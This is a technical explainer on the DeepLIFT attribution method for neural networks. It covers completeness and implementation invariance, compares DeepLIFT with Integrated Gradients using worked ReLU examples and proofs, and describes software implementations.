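# DeepLIFT: scores that add up but depend on how the network is built

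## What does DeepLIFT compute, and what are completeness and implementation invariance?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a single input, such as an image or a stretch of DNA. It assigns each feature of the input (each pixel or letter) a number, usually called an attribution, for how much that feature contributed to the output. DeepLIFT measures attributions against a second input, the reference, which the user chooses to represent a neutral case. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described the method in full in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

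Most arguments about DeepLIFT concern two properties, completeness and implementation invariance. An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output between the reference and the input. It is implementation invariant if it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT is complete but not implementation invariant.

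### Networks, gradients and backpropagation

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The commonest choice inside the network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

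The bias works as a threshold. In a toy animal classifier from *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), the weighted evidence for the "dog" unit totals about 3.6, below its threshold of 5, so the unit outputs 0. The evidence for the "human" unit totals about 19.5, above its threshold of 9, so that unit outputs about 10.5.

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has a complete network small enough to write out. It approximates the rule "if $x$ then $y$ else $z$" for inputs that are 0 or 1:

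$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + z)$$

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-5 + 10h_1 + 10h_2)$$

The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, the first hidden unit is 1, the second is 0, and the output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(5)$, or about 0.993.

The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output $F$ changes when feature $x_i$ moves slightly and the other features stay put. The gradient is the list of all these partial derivatives. Since a network is a function of a function of a function, one computes its gradient with the chain rule, which for two nested functions reads

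$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) = f'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x)$$

When several routes lead from an input to the output, the chain rule multiplies the local derivatives along each route and adds the products. Backpropagation applies the chain rule in an efficient order. A forward pass stores the value of every unit, then a backward pass runs from the output to the inputs, multiplying by the local derivative at each step. The local derivative of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. The derivative is undefined when the input is exactly 0, and the convention is to use 0 there.

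Engineers mostly use backpropagation in training, to differentiate the network's error with respect to its weights. It can also differentiate the output with respect to the input features, and attribution methods start from this version.

### The attribution problem and its reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the attribution problem its usual formal statement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A function $F$ maps $n$ input features to a single number. If the network has many outputs, $F$ is one of them, such as the score for "cat". They compare an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ with a reference $x'$, which they call a baseline. An attribution is a vector $A(x, x', F) = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

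Dividing a change in output among the input features is difficult only because of nonlinearities. In a linear model $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, moving from $x'$ to $x$ changes the output by $\sum_i w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, so feature $i$ contributes $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$.

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. The reference represents the input without that cause. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text, and they advise picking a reference on which the network's score is near zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background. For simulated DNA, they either use the background frequencies of the four letters (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G) or average the scores over several references made by shuffling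 the sequence.

Under this choice, a pixel that is black in both the image and the reference has not changed, so methods of this family give it a score of zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is a problem for a picture of a blackbird. The scores also don't describe causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from causal analysis. An attribution divides up a number that the model computed, and inferring the effect of an intervention from it requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

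### Two ways the gradient misleads

Gradient-times-input extends the linear case to networks by multiplying each feature's value by its gradient instead of its weight. This takes little compute and implicitly uses all zeros as the reference, but it can fail even on very small networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Let the reference be 0 and the input 2. Then $f(0) = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $f(2) = 1 - 0 = 1$, so the output rises by 1, entirely because of $x$. But $f$ increases only until $x = 1$ and is flat after that, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient-times-input. This is an example of saturation, in which a feature has already had its full effect and the local slope no longer reflects it.

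Perturbing the features one at a time does not help in general. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a two-input network that amounts to $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. If either input is reset to 0, the output is still 1, because the other input suffices. If both are reset, the output drops to 0. A test that resets one input at a time would therefore score both as irrelevant, as would the gradient.

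The other failure is a sudden jump in the score. Take a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.99$, the output and gradient-times-input are both 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient has switched from 0 to 1, so gradient-times-input gives $x$ a score of 10.01. Assigning −10 to the bias makes the scores add up to the output, but the bias is not an input feature, so a heatmap of pixels does not show it. In their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient-times-input could give unduly high scores to weak matches of a DNA pattern, which they attributed to this effect.

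DeepLIFT deals with both failures by comparing two points instead of taking a slope at one. It runs the network on the reference and on the actual input. For every unit, it records the difference-from-reference, written $\Delta$, which is the unit's value on the input minus its value on the reference. It then works backwards through the network as backpropagation does, but uses ratios of these differences instead of derivatives. In the saturated example, $\Delta x = 2$ and $\Delta f = 1$, so the ratio is ½ and the contribution of $x$ is ½ × 2 = 1. In the threshold example with a reference of 0, the contribution at $x = 10.01$ is 0.01, and it grows smoothly as $x$ increases.

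### Completeness

Attributions are hard to check because nobody has an independent list of the right scores. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated an attribution method's mistakes from the model's, so they looked instead at properties that a good method should have.

Completeness is the requirement that for every function, input and reference

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$$

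Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta, and they ask for more than the equation above. In DeepLIFT the contributions must add up for any target unit $t$ inside the network, over any set of earlier units that is necessary and sufficient to compute $t$:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Here $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the part of the change in $t$ that DeepLIFT assigns to the change in $x_i$. The property matters most when somebody will use the output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features. If the premium is 300 above the reference case, a customer can reasonably expect the amounts assigned to the listed reasons to add up to 300.

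Completeness is a fairly weak condition, though, because it fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. A method that always credited the whole change to the first feature would be complete and useless. Sundararajan and colleagues also asked for sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Completeness implies sensitivity only for methods that give unchanged features a score of zero, since the changed feature must then receive the entire sum. A complete method that can credit unchanged features might give the changed feature a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues make this correction to the original paper on the subject, in which Sundararajan and colleagues held that completeness implies sensitivity without that restriction.

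### Implementation invariance

Two networks $F$ and $G$ are functionally equivalent if $F(x) = G(x)$ for every possible input $x$. Their layers and weights can be as different as one likes. Implementation invariance is the requirement that

$$F(x) = G(x) \text{ for all } x \quad \Longrightarrow \quad A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G) \text{ for all } x, x'$$

Equivalent networks are easy to make. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. So does doubling every weight and the bias going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

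Training can also produce nearly equivalent networks. *Feedforward Neural Networks* trains a network on the "if $x$ then $y$ else $z$" rule. The result matches the rule to within 1%, but its hidden units are not the tidy ones shown earlier. The first is roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.47x - 2.74z + 2.74)$. The paper notes that other runs can give quite different weights.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for implementation invariance on the grounds that a network often has more adjustable weights than its function needs, so training may settle on different weights depending on where it started. If two sets of weights give the same function but different attributions, the attributions reflect something that doesn't affect how the network maps inputs to outputs.

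### Integrated Gradients, a method with both properties

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, Integrated Gradients, keeps the gradient but collects it at many points. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the input, averages each partial derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', F) = \Delta x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,\Delta x\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad \Delta x = x - x'$$

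Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$. On the right the integral passes inside the sum, and each term is $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Hence

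$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', F)$$

The proof needs care with ReLUs because they have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and has slope 0 almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0, even though the function rises from 0 to 1. A path can also run along a kink. For example, $\max(x, y)$ has no partial derivatives on the line $x = y$, which contains the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

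Lerma and Lucas corrected the theorem by adding two conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in its output is never more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common deep networks meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on the path.

For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. DeepLIFT gives the same attribution, as any complete method must when there is only one feature.

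A computer has to replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, so completeness holds only approximately. With five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0), two of the five slopes are 1, and the attribution is 0.8. With fifty points it is 0.96. The gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output is called the convergence delta. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the true change, and they advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off. DeepLIFT satisfies completeness exactly with one backward pass.

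Implementation invariance is easier to prove. A partial derivative is the limit of $(F(x + h e_i) - F(x))/h$ as $h$ shrinks to 0, where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 in feature $i$. This limit depends only on the values of $F$, so if $F$ and $G$ agree at every input, their derivatives agree wherever they exist, and so do the integrals of those derivatives. Backpropagation computes the gradient through the hidden units, but the chain rule guarantees the same result however the network is built.

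Kinks are a small exception. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $x$, whose slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation with the usual convention returns a slope of 0 at $x = 0$. Such an isolated point does not affect an integral.

### Two papers at one conference

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were developed at about the same time. Shrikumar and colleagues at Stanford released a first DeepLIFT preprint in 2016, with only the basic propagation rules. The fuller paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, followed in April 2017 and appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, as did the Integrated Gradients paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan of Google. The Google paper argued that DeepLIFT and an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, break implementation invariance because the chain rule does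 not hold in general for finite differences. Shrikumar and colleagues, who knew an earlier preprint from the Google group, agreed that integrating gradients fixes saturation and the threshold jump, but they objected to the amount of computation that numerical integration requires and argued that the results could still mislead.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists sensitivity and low computing requirements as DeepLIFT's strengths, but still faults it for violating implementation invariance and for needing its propagation rules adapted to each new architecture. Both weaknesses arise because DeepLIFT computes its scores unit by unit, which is also why they add up exactly. The result can depend on which units the network has, and each kind of unit needs its own rule. Integrated Gradients avoids both problems because it uses only the gradient of the whole function,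 but it needs dozens or hundreds of gradient computations, and its scores add up only approximately.

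## How does DeepLIFT change backpropagation so that the scores add up?

DeepLIFT changes only the numbers that the backward pass multiplies, using ratios of differences-from-reference in place of slopes. The whole computation has six steps:

1. Run the network on the reference and store the value of every unit.
2. Run the network on the actual input and store the values again.
3. Subtract the reference values from the actual values to get Δ for every unit.
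4. Compute a multiplier for each link between a unit and the units it feeds directly.
5. Work back from the chosen output to the input features, multiplying the multipliers along each route and adding up the routes.
6. Multiply each feature's total multiplier by that feature's Δ. The product is its attribution.

The reference run produces the same values for every input that shares the reference, so software can store and reuse them. Each backward pass computes the scores for one output, so covering all ten classes of a digit classifier takes ten passes.

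### Multipliers for a single layer

The multiplier from a unit $x$ to a target unit $t$ is the contribution of $x$ divided by the change in $x$:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is a contribution divided by $\Delta x$, and a partial derivative is the same ratio for an infinitely small change. Multiplying by $\Delta x$ recovers the contribution, so multipliers and contributions carry the same information. But multipliers are safer to pass from layer to layer, because passing contributions would mean dividing by the Δ of each hidden unit, which can be tiny. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) chose multipliers for this reason in *Not Just A Black Box*, the preprint with the first version of DeepLIFT.

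The linear rule covers weighted sums, which include both fully connected and convolutional layers. Let $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and mark reference values with a superscript 0. Then

$$\Delta y = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i^0\Big) = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$$

Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$, the same number that ordinary backpropagation uses. The bias $b$ has the same value in both runs and cancels, so DeepLIFT never gives a bias a score.

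The Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with a single input, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. If $y = f(x)$, nothing except $x$ can have changed $y$, so completeness requires the contribution of $x$ to be the whole of $\Delta y$. Hence

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

For a ReLU this ratio has a simple reading. If the unit's input is positive in both runs, the multiplier is 1, and if it is negative in both, the multiplier is 0. If it crosses zero, the multiplier is the fraction of the interval between the two values that lies above zero. (RevealCancel, the alternative to the Rescale rule, tracks positive and negative contributions separately.)

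Most hidden units are a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity. Write $z$ for the weighted sum and $h = f(z)$ for the unit's output. Applying both rules gives

$$C_{\Delta x_i \Delta h} = w_i \Delta x_i \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta z} = \frac{w_i \Delta x_i}{\sum_k w_k \Delta x_k}\,\Delta h$$

Each input's share of $\Delta h$ therefore equals its share of the change in the weighted sum. In an example from the 2016 preprint, two inputs each fall from 0 to −1, which switches off a ReLU and lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is 0 for both inputs. One input has twice the other's weight, so DeepLIFT assigns it two thirds of the −0.4 change in output, about −0.27, and the other about −0.13.

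### A saturated network, step by step

The previous section used the network $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ to show how gradients fail under saturation. With the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the two forward passes give these values:

| Unit | Reference | Input | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
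| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The linear rule gives a multiplier of −1 from each input to $z$ and from $h$ to $y$. The Rescale rule gives the ReLU a multiplier of $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$, since half of the interval from 1 to −1 lies above zero. The total multiplier for each input is $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Both inputs changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the change of 1 in the output.

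Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the same numbers except at the ReLU, where a slope of 0 wipes out both scores.

The ReLU's bias of 1 gets no score here, but it still affects the inputs' scores. If the bias were 1.5, $z$ would fall from 1.5 to −0.5. Three quarters of that interval lies above zero, so the multiplier would be 0.75 and each input would score 0.75. The scores would still add up to the change in the output, which would rise by 1.5, from −0.5 to 1.

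### Why the total survives several layers

Both rules are complete for a single step. What remains is to show that chaining the steps keeps the total intact. Let inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ feed hidden units $h_1, \ldots, h_k$, which in turn feed a target $t$. Shrikumar and colleagues define the multiplier from an input to the target by the chain rule for multipliers:

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}$$

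Suppose that the rules are complete at each stage, so that

$$\sum_{i} m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\,\Delta x_i = \Delta h_j \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{j} m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}\,\Delta h_j = \Delta t$$

Now add up the contributions of all the inputs, substitute the chain rule, and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}$$

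$$= \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t} \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\,\Delta x_i$$

$$= \sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}\,\Delta h_j = \Delta t$$

We can swap the order of the sums because both are finite. For a deeper network, the same argument applies one layer at a time. Once a layer's contributions add up to $\Delta t$, that layer can replace the hidden units in the proof for the layer before it.

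The proof also gives the size of the error when a rule is not complete. If the contributions to hidden unit $h_j$ add up to $\Delta h_j + e_j$ instead of $\Delta h_j$, the final total is off by $\sum_j m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}\, e_j$. A single operation with an incomplete rule therefore makes the total wrong, unless its error cancels against another or is multiplied by zero on the way to the output.

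The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, unlike the chain rule in calculus, which is a theorem about derivatives. The proof shows only that this definition is consistent with completeness. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues derive the rule from an assumption they call linear composition, under which a unit that accounts for some fraction of the change in a later unit inherits the same fraction of that later unit's contribution to the target. This is a natural way to pass credit backwards, but completeness does not require it, because many other ways of dividing the credit give the same total.

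In practice, the sums are exact up to rounding. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a software library for analysing models of biological sequences, checks this on a convolutional network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The test sequence is 2,114 letters long with a GATA2 binding pattern in the middle, and the references are 20 shuffled copies of it. For the network's predicted total count, the sum of the scores differs from the true change in the prediction by at most about 0.0000002 for any of the 20 references.

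### When a difference is zero or nearly zero

The Rescale rule divides by $\Delta x$, so it is undefined when a nonlinearity receives the same input in both runs. This can happen even when the features feeding it have changed, if their effects cancel.

The network for "if $x$ then $y$ else $z$" from the previous section provides an example. Its hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + z)$, and the number that enters the final sigmoid is $s = -5 + 10h_1 + 10h_2$. Take (0, 0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1, 1) as the input, so that $s$ rises from −5 to 5. The weighted sum in $h_1$ goes from −1 to 1, which gives that ReLU a multiplier of 0.5. The weighted sum in $h_2$ is 0 in both runs, because the changes in $x$ and $z$ cancel, and the ratio is 0/0. Call the missing multiplier $g$. The contributions to $s$ are then

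$$C_x = 5 - 10g, \qquad C_y = 5, \qquad C_z = 10g$$

They add up to 10 whatever $g$ is, so completeness cannot settle the matter.

Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient in such cases. As $\Delta x$ shrinks to 0, the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$ approaches the derivative wherever the derivative exists, so the switch from ratio to gradient is smooth there. In this example, the input to $h_2$ is exactly at the ReLU's kink, where the slope is usually set to 0 by convention. The scores are then 5 for $x$, 5 for $y$ and 0 for $z$, which is sensible because $z$ doesn't affect the output when $x$ is 1. Setting the slope to 1 would instead give −5, 5 and 10. These scores have the same total, but the largest one goes to $z$.

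Software needs a threshold for "nearly zero", because dividing two very small rounded numbers gives an unreliable result. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, switches to the gradient when the change is smaller than $10^{-10}$ and lets the user adjust the threshold to suit the model's numerical precision. The threshold in tangermeme is $10^{-6}$.

When $|\Delta x|$ is below the threshold, the unit's contribution is $f'(x)\,\Delta x$ instead of $\Delta y$, so the scores may not add up exactly. For a ReLU, both quantities lie between 0 and $\Delta x$, so the error at that unit cannot exceed the threshold.

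### Backpropagation with average slopes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as a modified gradient. They write the ordinary derivative as the chain rule's sum over paths, keep the weights $w$ as they are, and replace the slope $f'(z)$ of every nonlinearity with some other function $g(z)$:

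$$\frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \Big(\prod w_p \prod g(z)_p\Big)$$

Their Proposition 2 states that DeepLIFT's contribution from feature $i$ is

$$\Delta x_i \cdot \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

where $z^0$ is the nonlinearity's input in the reference run. The proof compares the two procedures piece by piece. The chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the ordinary chain rule. The multiplier of a linear step is its weight, which is also its derivative. Only the nonlinearities differ, and there the Rescale multiplier is exactly $g$.

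By the fundamental theorem of calculus, $g(z)$ is also the average slope of $f$ between $z^0$ and $z$:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0} = \frac{1}{z - z^0}\int_{z^0}^{z} f'(u)\,du$$

DeepLIFT averages the gradient at each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages together, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. The two methods can disagree because a product of averages generally differs from the average of a product.

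With a reference of zeros, the same formula also gives two older methods. Setting $g(z) = f'(z)$ gives gradient-times-input. Setting $g(z) = f(z)/z$ gives a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that the Google group criticised alongside DeepLIFT.

With an all-zero reference, DeepLIFT can improve on gradient-times-input in a ReLU network only if the network has biases. Without biases, every unit is 0 in the reference run, so DeepLIFT's ratio is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)/z$, which is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. This is the slope of the ReLU, so DeepLIFT gives the same scores as gradient-times-input. Shrikumar and colleagues made a similar point in the 2016 preprint, crediting DeepLIFT's better results on images and DNA to the nonzero biases of real networks.

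### Why the modified gradient was easy to put into software

The original *DeepLIFT* package, from Kundaje's laboratory, implements the method with its own versions of network layers. Users must convert a trained model into these layers before computing scores. The package can do this automatically for models saved in the Keras format if they use dense or convolutional layers and one of a few activation functions. Users must rebuild other models by hand.

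Ancona and colleagues' formulation makes the conversion unnecessary. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already perform backpropagation on any network built in them, and they let a programmer override the gradient of a chosen operation. To get DeepLIFT scores, a programmer overrides the gradient of each nonlinearity with the average slope, runs backpropagation as usual, and multiplies the result by $\Delta x$. The linear layers need no changes. Ancona and colleagues print a five-line TensorFlow override for layer-wise relevance propagation.

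Captum follows this plan. It puts the input and the reference in one batch, runs a single forward pass on both, and records the inputs and outputs of each nonlinear module. In the backward pass, it multiplies the signal arriving at each of these modules by $\Delta\text{output}/\Delta\text{input}$. Finally, it multiplies the result by the difference between the input and the reference. The reference is all zeros unless the user supplies another.

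kundajelab confirms that versions of this kind give the same results as the Rescale rule on the architectures in the 2017 paper: matrix multiplications, convolutions and nonlinearities with one input. It recommends them to users whose networks its own package cannot handle. They do not support RevealCancel, which is hard to express as a gradient override. Operations with several varying inputs, such as the product of two units, also need rules of their own, because Proposition 2 assumes that each nonlinearity takes only one input.

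### Explaining the logit or the probability

A classifier usually ends in a sigmoid, or in a softmax if there are several classes. Both turn unbounded scores, called logits, into probabilities. DeepLIFT can explain either the logit or the probability, and completeness holds for whichever one the user picks.

For a single sigmoid, explaining the probability instead of the logit does not change the ranking of features within one input. Every route ends with the same sigmoid, so its multiplier scales all the scores equally. In the "if $x$ then $y$ else $z$" example, the logit rises by 10 and the probability by about 0.987, so the multiplier is about 0.0987 and the scores of 5, 5 and 0 become about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.

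Scores are hard to compare across inputs because the scaling factor varies. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the output $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ and a reference of (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output rises by 0.5 to almost exactly 1, so $x_1$ scores 0.5 and $x_2$ scores 0. At (100, 100) the output is also almost exactly 1 (the paper misprints it as close to 0). The rise is still 0.5, but the two features share it and score 0.25 each.

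| Input | Scores for the probability | Scores for the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

The value of $x_1$ has doubled, but its score for the probability has halved. A probability cannot rise above 1, so under completeness each feature gets a smaller score when several of them push the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit. Scores for the logit don't add up to a change in probability, so anyone who needs scores in percentage points has to explain the probability and accept that a strong feature can get a low score.

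kundajelab likewise advises users to explain the logit for sigmoid and softmax outputs. The sample code under that advice selects the last layer, however, so a user who copies it unchanged for a classifier will get scores for the probability.

A softmax over $n$ classes with logits $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ gives class $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{c_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so it changes none of the probabilities. A feature that raises all the logits by 3 has no effect on the prediction, yet DeepLIFT would give it a score of 3 for each class. To remove this common part, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's mean contribution across the classes. If the feature contributes $d_i$ to the logit of class $i$, its adjusted score for that class is

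$$\tilde{d}_i = d_i - \bar{d}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{d_1 + \cdots + d_n}{n}$$

The feature that contributes 3 to every class now scores 0. One that contributes 4, 1 and 1 to three classes has a mean of 2, so its adjusted scores are 2, −1 and −1. Summing the adjusted scores over all the features gives

$$\sum_{\text{features}} \tilde{d}_i = \Delta c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta c_j$$

so completeness still holds, but for the change in a class's logit relative to the average logit.

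In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues get the same result by changing the network beforehand. For each unit that feeds the softmax layer, they subtract the mean of its outgoing weights from each of those weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and centres the contributions without a separate step for every feature.

The adjustment applies only to logits, because softmax already removes any amount shared by all of them. Captum therefore subtracts nothing when its target is a softmax probability. It explains whatever number the model returns, so a user who wants scores for centred logits has to make the model return them. tangermeme uses such a model for a GATA2 output that is a probability distribution over 1,000 DNA positions. The model subtracts the mean from the 1,000 logits, multiplies each result by its softmax probability, and adds up the products, giving DeepLIFT a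 single number to explain.

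## Why can two networks that compute the same function get different scores?

DeepLIFT computes its scores by multiplying ratios for individual units. Rebuilding a network with different units changes those ratios, so the scores can change even if the output stays the same for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved this with two networks small enough to check by hand.

### Two networks, one function

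The networks take two features and contain three ReLUs each:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same architecture and the same weights. In both, each feature feeds its own hidden ReLU, and the output ReLU receives the first hidden value minus the second. Both also have a bias of −1, but $f$ has it at the output unit and $g$ has it at the first hidden unit. So DeepLIFT's scores can differ between two parameter settings of a single architecture.

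To prove that $f = g$ everywhere, split the inputs into two cases.

- If $x_1 \geq 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 = x_1 - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. The two output units receive the same number, so the outputs are equal.
- If $x_1 < 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ is below 1, so the output unit of $f$ receives a negative number. In $g$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ is 0, so the output unit receives $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is at most 0. Both outputs are 0.

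The networks differ internally. At the reference input, (0, 0), the output unit receives −1 in $f$ and 0 in $g$. The final ReLU turns both numbers into 0, so the outputs don't show this difference, but DeepLIFT also uses the internal values.

With (3, 1) as the input, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives each ReLU the following multiplier:

| ReLU | Its input, reference to actual | Its output, reference to actual | Multiplier |
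|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, fed by $x_1$ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| $f$, fed by $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $f$, output | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| $g$, fed by $x_1$ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/3 |
| $g$, fed by $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $g$, output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The linear steps contribute a weight of 1 on the route from $x_1$ and −1 on the route from $x_2$. Multiplying along each route, and then by the change in the feature, gives the scores for $f$:

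$$C_{x_1} = 3 \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5, \qquad C_{x_2} = 1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5$$

and for $g$:

$$C_{x_1} = 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \times 1 = 2, \qquad C_{x_2} = 1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times 1 = -1$$

Both pairs add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ counts for twice as much in $g$ as in $f$.

The scores differ because the bias acts at a different point in each network. Without the bias, both networks would output 2 at this input, and the scores would be 3 and −1. The bias lowers the output by 1. In $g$ it acts on $x_1$ alone, so only the score for $x_1$ falls, from 3 to 2. In $f$ it acts after the two features have been combined, and the Rescale rule halves both scores. DeepLIFT never gives a bias its own score, but moving a bias can still shift credit from one feature to another.

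The gradient at (3, 1) is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ in both networks. Gradient-times-input therefore gives 3 and −1 for both, which satisfies implementation invariance but adds up to 2 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients gives both networks 1.5 and −0.5, and RevealCancel also happens to score these two networks alike.

A few months earlier, the Google group's *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had given another pair of networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores, with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the reference.

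### Does the chain rule fail?

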